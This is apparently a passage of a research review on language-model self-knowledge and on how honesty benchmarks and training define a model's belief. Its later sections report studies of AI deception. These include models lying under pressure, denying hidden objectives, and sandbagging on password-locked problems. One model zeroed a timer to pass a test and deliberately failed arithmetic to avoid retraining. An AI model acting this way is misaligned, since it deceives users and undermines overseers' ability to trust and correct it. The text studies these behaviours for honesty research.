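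Early tests were not encouraging. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave three OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, but with 15 under another rule on the list the models received. The researchers asked for the next number in one prompt and the rule in another. The two answers agreed 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, the weakest of the three, and 82% for GPT-4. Choosing at random among valid answers would have produced agreement 9–15% of the time.

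Bartsch and colleagues then asked each model whether its own rule and number were consistent. The two weaker models tended to rate their answers as consistent when they weren't. GPT-4, the most consistent model, underrated its own consistency. A model could fail this check through bad arithmetic alone, so the check is only weak evidence about self-knowledge.

Another of their tests, which comes closer to it, asked the models to list all the valid next numbers. The models listed at most 41% of them. Yet text-davinci-003 usually gave the valid alternatives a higher probability than any wrong number, so having several answers available was evidently not enough for a model to list them.

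### Describing the spread of one's own answers

In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 open models with factual questions, such as who was Australia's first prime minister. They sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and separately asked it to summarize every answer it considered possible. If the model named Edmund Barton in about 70% of its answers and Andrew Fisher in most of the others, a good summary might be "I'm 70% sure it was Edmund Barton, but it could also have been Andrew Fisher".

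To score a summary, Kirchhof and colleagues took another answer from the same model and removed a word. A second model then guessed the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. For comparison, they also scored the model's single most likely answer on its own.

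| Model | Single answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary after seeing 20 of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

These models described their own answers less accurately when they tried to list the possibilities than when they gave a single answer. Models trained to reason did no better. The summaries listed possibilities that the model rarely or never gave as answers, even though they looked right.

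Qwen2.5 72B gave essentially the same answer every time on about 54% of the questions. Its summary after reasoning still offered several possibilities for two thirds of those questions, compared with 85% of the questions where its answers varied. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the actual spread of answers. That slightly overstates it, but a user could not infer much about that spread from the hedging.

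They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on 10,000 good summaries. Its summaries improved for the questions used in training but not for new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the summaries instead of learning to draw on its own tendencies.

Nearly all the models did better when they were shown 10 or 20 of their own answers. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries were then about as good as the ones people wrote from the same kind of samples. The models could summarise a spread of answers they were shown, but they couldn't tell what the spread was without sampling it.

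But all of these answers came from repeating one prompt, so even a perfect summary of them would leave out the variation caused by wording. Covering that variation too can take about thirty differently worded prompts.

### Introspection in newer models

Some later results are more favourable to unaided self-knowledge. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two actions in ethical dilemmas, reasoning through each dilemma ten times. They then asked the models to predict, without reasoning, which action they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. Across all the paper's tasks, models also tended to predict their own behaviour better than other models could.

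In one task that bears directly on wording, a model received one of its own responses and five versions of the question, and had to pick the version that had produced the response. Models scored between 36% and 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. But models that did well on one task often did poorly on another, so a good score on dilemmas doesn't show that a model can accurately describe how its answers about bridges vary.

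*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that current models have a limited ability, in some circumstances, to answer questions about their internal states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as adding an activation pattern, such as the one for writing in capitals, to the model while it handles a simple query. Noticing a pattern that is present now is a different skill from knowing how one would have answered a differently worded question.

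The survey calls the overall evidence on such access "mixed". In one positive result, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's verdicts matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

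A model can also be asked to report its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its sampling is and hence how much its answers vary when someone repeats a prompt. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts Comsa and Shanahan's finding that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But when the prompt asks for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reports a low temperature, so it may be inferring the setting from the style of the request, as any reader could.

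The subtitle of *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) states a similar conclusion, that language models' self-reports are generic. The study asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, both with and without their own measured history as examples. It also asked an "analyst" the question about the same history. This control is useful because a model that predicts its own behavior well from its records may only be good at interpreting the records.

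### Reports that change with the prompt

A model's report that its answers vary is also an answer, and it may change with the prompt too. The closest evidence concerns stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models to express their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing to answer or pass. If all three expressed one underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in much the same order. But the correlation was only 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

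The stated confidence was 90% or higher in 87% of responses, which limits how strong any correlation could be. But the models also passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns none, so passing is inconsistent with the stated confidence.

On the 842 questions where the comparison was possible, agreement among ten sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as the confidence labels did. The labels were better calibrated once the researchers had adjusted them, but good calibration doesn't require telling right answers from wrong ones. About 28% of the answers were right, so a model that assigned 28% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the user decide which answers to trust.

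Gentler changes to the confidence question do less damage. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored the robustness of stated confidence, which averaged 0.913 when the request for confidence varied and 0.986 when the request for an answer varied. Models with 32 billion weights or fewer were less steady, especially when they had to choose among verbal labels. That fits the poor results of the small Qwen models, which have at most 7 billion weights.

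A report that stays the same across prompts can still be wrong. The models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) answered 16–29% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly, and their stated confidence was on average 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Their confidence was still too high when they were asked in a second way.

Asking for the report can also change the answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models gave a confidence score with each answer while someone tried to persuade them to change their answers. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, they resisted persuasion less well than when they gave no score.

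Training might make such reports more faithful, but the attempts so far have been disappointing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state, as its confidence, how often its sampled answers agree. The version the researchers planned in advance failed, and they got the method to work only by changing it after seeing the results.

### Where the work goes

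A model that says "My answers to this range from 0.60 to 0.80" is making a factual claim about itself. Making that claim accurately takes evidence, which someone has to collect by running the prompts. Even if sincerity doesn't require accuracy, the model still needs a settled belief about its own answers to report the range sincerely. The results on stated confidence suggest that smaller models, at least, often lack such a belief, so reporting a range runs into the same problem as reporting a single answer.

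Sampling avoids this problem because the model summarises text that it can read and others can check. But it takes longer: in tests by Kirchhof and colleagues, a single answer took about 1.6 seconds on average, and a summary of 20 sampled answers took 4.5 seconds.

Once a model has done that sampling, reporting the variation may save very little work compared with resolving it. A model that has found 0.80 and 0.60 only has to average them to reach 0.70. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answer a question correctly for at least one paraphrase of it, and that having a model paraphrase the question itself recovers some of those correct answers. A model that has already sampled its answers might as well use them to improve the one it gives. Reporting the variation saves more work when resolving it would require searching through many related claims, or judging how much a stranger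 knows about bridges.

A model can sincerely say "My answers can depend on how you ask" without surveying its answers to different prompts, because this is true of language models in general and the model can learn it in training. But if it adds the same warning to every answer, including the capital of France and the date of an obscure bridge, the user can't tell which answer to check.

### When a description of the variation helps

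The editor will print "nineteenth-century" only if the probability is at least 0.75. If the model reports 0.70, she leaves the description out. If it reports a range of 0.60 to 0.80, she learns that her decision depends on how she words the question, which is a good reason to look up the date.

If she can't look up the answer, the range is less useful, because she still has to decide and would probably average the two numbers, which the model could have done for her. She also doesn't need the range if the gap comes from a known lean towards "yes" that the model can correct.

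On a question of value such as Ruth's, an average of her answers would be of little use. If she names her conflicting considerations instead, the interviewer at least learns her reasons and can ask about them.

A list of alternative answers can help even when it describes the model poorly. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5 72B's single answers contained the correct answer 71.3% of the time, compared with 74.1% for its summaries after reasoning and 76.0% for its summaries of sampled answers. The longer list helps a researcher who can check several candidates, but someone who needs one date for a plaque still has to choose.

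## How honesty tests and training treat unsettled beliefs

Models can't yet reliably describe how their own answers vary, so the people who test and train them for honesty have to deal with the variation themselves. To judge whether a statement was sincere, they need a belief to compare it with. When a model's answers conflict, they can exclude the question, penalize the model for the conflict, or treat one of the answers as its belief.

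### How MASK decides what a model believes

*The MASK Benchmark* sets such questions aside. It contains 1,500 examples, each about a claim that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has five steps:

1. The model receives a *pressure prompt*, which gives it a reason to say something false about the claim. It might have to write a press statement, for example.
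2. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the claim three times without any pressure. If the claim has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two indirect questions about it.
3. Another model reads the replies and records which answer each one gives, if any.
4. If the replies given without pressure agree, that answer counts as the model's belief. If they disagree, or the model doesn't know, the label is "no belief".
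5. A program compares the belief with what the model said under pressure. A clear statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

The belief doesn't have to be true, so a model that always says the poverty rate was below 5%, with or without pressure, counts as honest.

The researchers tried to apply pressure without supplying evidence, so they avoided prompts that might change the belief itself, such as ones claiming that "new evidence suggests" something. This is hard to guarantee, since even telling a model which company made it may change what it believes.

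The checks in step 4 are fairly lenient. Asking the same question three times reveals only sampling variation, and strong models show little of that. The indirect questions are more demanding, but there are only two. The checks also compare answers but not confidence. The bridge model gives "before 1900" a probability of 0.80 or 0.60 depending on the wording, but its best guess is the same both times, so it would probably pass.

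A model can also pass by luck. Suppose it has no settled view and says "before 1900" four times out of five, whatever the prompt. The chance that it gives the same answer to all five questions is

0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The test would therefore attribute a belief to the model in about a third of such cases. If the model answers again under pressure that has no effect on it, it will contradict that supposed belief about 20% of the time, and the test will record a lie.

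This kind of luck probably explains only a small part of the results. After GPT-4o made its statements, the researchers asked it a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking it out of its role. Its answer about whether it had lied matched the test's result in 83.6% of the clear cases.

Larger models pass the consistency checks more often. The paper takes this as further evidence that models have beliefs, and the result fits what Smolin and Wilder found about the most capable models.

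### What the honesty score leaves out

MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so honest statements, evasive statements and cases of "no belief" all count the same. The table shows the effect on three models, with all figures in per cent. The last three columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score | Lies as a share of clear cases |
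|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 67 |

Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score of any model in the paper's full results, although it is very small and its beliefs were accurate on only 23% of the examples. Its score is high mostly because the researchers often couldn't get both a clear belief and a clear statement from it to compare. When they did get both, it lied about half the time, more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

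The paper partly addresses this problem by checking how its results change without the examples on which a model had no belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Dropping those examples made the correlation weaker but still negative, so small models look more honest partly because they have fewer beliefs to contradict. On a stricter version of the test, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs, dropping the examples removed the correlation.

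Leaving out cases of "no belief" is reasonable in a test for lies, because a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. But even a high score then doesn't show how a model handles questions it has no settled view on. A user who asks Llama 3.2 1B when a bridge was finished, for example, may get a confident date even if the model has no settled belief about it.

### Counting inconsistency as dishonesty

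Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the opposite choice in an older benchmark, *BEHONEST*, by treating consistency as one of three parts of honesty, along with knowing the limits of one's knowledge and not deceiving people. In their view, an honest model should "remain steadfast, not wavering due to irrelevant conditions".

Researchers tested the consistency of nine models in four ways. They changed the spacing and capital letters in a prompt, and they showed the model worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. They also asked the model whether its own answer was reasonable, and they challenged a correct or incorrect answer by asking "Are you sure?" and suggesting a wrong alternative.

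These tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Llama 3 70B had the highest rate in the study of endorsing its own answers, 94.4%, but the lowest rate of keeping them when the user suggested another answer, 33.6%. GPT-4o kept its answers 94.2% of the time.

One advantage of this approach over MASK's is that a model can't improve its score by having no settled view. It also resembles the commitment account of sincerity, on which a speaker has to stand by what she says. But it would count Ruth as partly dishonest because the order of the questions changed her answer, even though she wasn't hiding anything. Chern and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a model that changes its answers deliberately from one that can't keep them steady, which is a version of this problem.

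A model could also do well on these consistency tests by repeating the same lie every time. Users need consistency, but calling it honesty makes it harder to tell whether a model needs to stop lying or to settle its beliefs.

### Defining belief relative to a context

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tie belief to one context at a time. They want to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that a model believes to be false. In their definition, a model believes a claim in a context if at least one of these conditions holds:

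- The context contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a tool the model has used.
- The context puts pressure on the model to deny the claim, and the model would very probably assert it if the pressure were gone and everything else stayed the same.
- The model did well in training on material that it could have learned only by taking the claim to be true.

This definition lets an instance that has read the town records believe something about the bridge that other instances don't.

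The user's remark, "I think it was later", is harder to classify because the researchers have to judge whether it is pressure or evidence. If it is only pressure, they should ask what the model would say without it. The model would say "before 1900", so if it gives in and says "1900 or later", it is knowingly stating a falsehood. If the user is a historian who cites a source, the remark may be clear evidence, and the same answer would be sincere.

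Any one of the conditions is enough for belief, so they can conflict. Suppose a model learned in training that a bridge opened in 1894, then reads a clear statement that it opened in 1905. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model believes both that the bridge opened before 1900 and that it didn't, so asserting either would count as a knowing falsehood.

The reversed question about the bridge contains no evidence and puts no pressure on the model. So unless training gave the model a firm belief about the date, under the definition it does not have one in that conversation, and it cannot be knowingly stating a falsehood when it reports either 0.80 or 0.60.

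### What honesty training uses as the belief

Training a model to be honest also requires a belief to aim at. Wang and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared ways of making Claude models more honest in five situations where the models tended to lie. In each, the researchers had a different reason to think that the model knew better:

| Situation | What the model says | Why the researchers think it knows better |
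|---|---|---|
| MASK | A falsehood that suits its role | It answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harmful purpose | A wrong answer to a user who seems to want to misuse it | It answers correctly when the purpose is harmless |
| Password | A wrong solution to a maths problem | It usually solves the problem when the prompt contains a password |
| Coded instruction | That it knows of no secret instruction | It follows the instruction |
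| Hidden goal | That it has no hidden goal | They trained it to pursue the goal, and it sometimes reveals it in other prompts |

The most effective training used general examples of honesty unrelated to these situations. In one example, the developer's instructions tell a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults, and when the user asks whether it has any deceptive instructions, the assistant says it does. This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%.

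The researchers got the honest replies for these examples by adding an instruction to be honest to Claude's prompt. So even in training, the model's "belief" was its answer to another prompt. This hardly matters for the car-repair assistant, because the deceptive instruction is in the context. On a question about an obscure bridge, though, the same instruction to be honest might produce one more answer that differs from the rest.

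The researchers also kept unsettled beliefs out of the tests. In the situations with the harmful purpose and the password, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 75% of 20 attempts under the more favourable prompt. They counted the modified model as honest if its accuracy under the less favourable prompt was within 20 percentage points of the accuracy under the more favourable one. For example, if the model answered a question correctly 90% of the time with the password, it would need at least 70% without it.

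This rule excludes questions on which the model's answers vary a lot or on which it has a firm but false belief. On the remaining questions, a sincere answer is therefore always correct in these two situations. That makes lies easier to find, but an intervention that makes the model more accurate when it has no password will look the same as one that makes it more sincere.

The password situation comes closest to an unsettled belief. The researchers had trained the model to imitate a weaker model without the password and a stronger one with it. They considered that it might believe its wrong solutions, or that its beliefs might depend so much on the context that neither set was what it really believed. To test this, they had the model continue the conversation as the user. The simulated user pointed out a mistake in 77% of the wrong solutions but also in 40% of the correct ones. This suggests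 the model had some idea which solutions were wrong, although its judgment was far from reliable.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues say that a model may hold different beliefs in two contexts "without either of them representing the model's 'real' belief." They think their five situations mostly avoid this problem. However, their definition of a lie includes false statements that a model makes out of temporary confusion when it generally knows better, because they want to find every error the model could help detect. The definition suits that purpose, but some of what they call lies would be innocent mistakes in a person.

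### Confessions

A confession is easier to check when it is about something the model has just done. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half, the model answered a factual question wrongly and admitted, when asked, that its answer was false. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor. The original model never admitted to having a hidden objective, while the trained model almost always did and rarely reported one when it had none.

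In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether these admissions have to match what is true or what the model believes. They selected difficult questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, and treated that answer as its belief. One version of the training had the model call this answer false, which was accurate, and the other had it call the answer true, which was inaccurate but matched its belief.

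After training on the accurate version, the model mostly stopped confessing to hidden objectives in the longer tasks. After training on the version that matched its belief, it confessed much more often, though less than after the original training. So training a model to say true things it doesn't believe doesn't seem to teach it to be honest elsewhere. But because of how the researchers chose the questions, this result covers only cases where the model has a fairly steady answer.

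OpenAI also trained GPT-5-Thinking to confess to bad behaviour. Researchers rewarded its confessions only for honesty and didn't penalise it for the behaviour it confessed to, according to a December 2025 MIT Technology Review report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*. They then gave it tasks designed to make it lie or cheat, and it confessed in 11 of 12 sets of tests.

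In one test, the researchers asked for code that would solve a problem impossibly fast. The model set the timer to zero and later said so. In another, the model had reason to think that a high score would lead to retraining, and it deliberately answered five of ten arithmetic questions wrong. Its written reasoning contained the plan, and the model admitted to it in its confession.

Both tests had a record to compare the confession with, the code in one and the reasoning in the other. The model had to report a belief about what it had done or planned a moment earlier. A belief about when a bridge was finished leaves no such record unless the model has reasoned about it, and even then, as Smolin and Wilder found, different reasoning might have led to a different answer.

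### What a reward for sincerity would teach

Suppose developers want to reward sincere answers about the bridge. As Friedl and colleagues point out, developers can't observe a model's belief, so they can't directly reward the model for stating it. They could ask a neutral question, use the reply as a reference answer, and reward the model for matching it in other conversations. This rewards sincerity if the belief is settled, but otherwise the result depends on how the developers set up the reward.

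The model might learn to match whatever answer the reference prompt produces. If the developers always use the direct question, the reference is 0.80, and the model gets the highest reward by reporting 0.80 however the user asks. Its answers would then agree with each other, but only because training matched them all to the wording the developers happened to pick. If the direct question biases the model towards "yes", the training would spread that bias to every other wording.

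Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about rewards for correct answers. If the people or software judging the answers make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, an agent that gets good enough at earning the reward will reproduce those mistakes. Their proof doesn't cover unsettled beliefs, but a lean toward one answer that comes from the reference prompt is the same kind of predictable mistake.

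The model might instead learn to hedge. Suppose the reward uses the same points as the test by Ghosh and colleagues, where answering scores better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. If the reference answer is "before 1900" just 60% of the time, the model scores higher on average by saying that it isn't sure. This could be a good result, because "I'm not sure" is a sincere answer when a model has no settled view. But a reward that scores evasive answers as highly as honest ones, as MASK's honesty score does, wouldn't teach the model to hedge only on those questions. A model trained to raise that score could evade every question, or answer the neutral prompts inconsistently so that it has no recorded belief to contradict. MASK was designed as a test, and anyone who used it for training would have to score evasions and inconsistent answers differently.

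The third possibility is that the model consolidates its answers. The reward would encourage this more if the reference answers came from many wordings and from related questions, such as who was king when the bridge opened. Even then, the model would earn the full reward for any position it held consistently, whether that was a probability of 0.70 or 0.10. As with training for consistency, the model might settle on a falsehood, and the reward wouldn't show whether it had weighed any reasons.

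There seems to be no direct evidence on which of these happens. Studies of honesty training mostly select questions on which the model's belief is clear, so they can't show what the same training does when the belief is unclear.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that models respond differently to training that matches their beliefs than to training that merely matches the facts. If so, rewarding a model for a reference answer it gives only half the time might teach it less about honesty than rewarding it for one it gives consistently. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues left out questions that the model answered inconsistently.

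*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives some reason to expect that models will agree with whatever earns the reward. It compared an earlier and a later version of a model from OpenAI's o3 line during reinforcement learning. In one test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Its willingness to lie depended only slightly on its beliefs about the grader in the earlier version, but heavily in the later one. The paper warns that such a model might behave honestly only because it infers that someone is grading its honesty. This training didn't reward sincerity about unsettled questions, so the result only shows that training with rewards can make honesty depend more on what a model believes about the grader.

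A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose questions on which a model's answers change with the wording, reward it for matching its answer to one wording, and then test it on wordings and related questions not used in training. If the model had only learned to match the reference answers, its reports about the bridge would agree, but it might still name Edward VII as king when the bridge opened. If it had learned to hedge, the researchers could check whether it also hedged about the capital of France. If it had consolidated its beliefs, its related answers and its bets should change too, and it should still revise its answer about the bridge when a historian shows it the town records.
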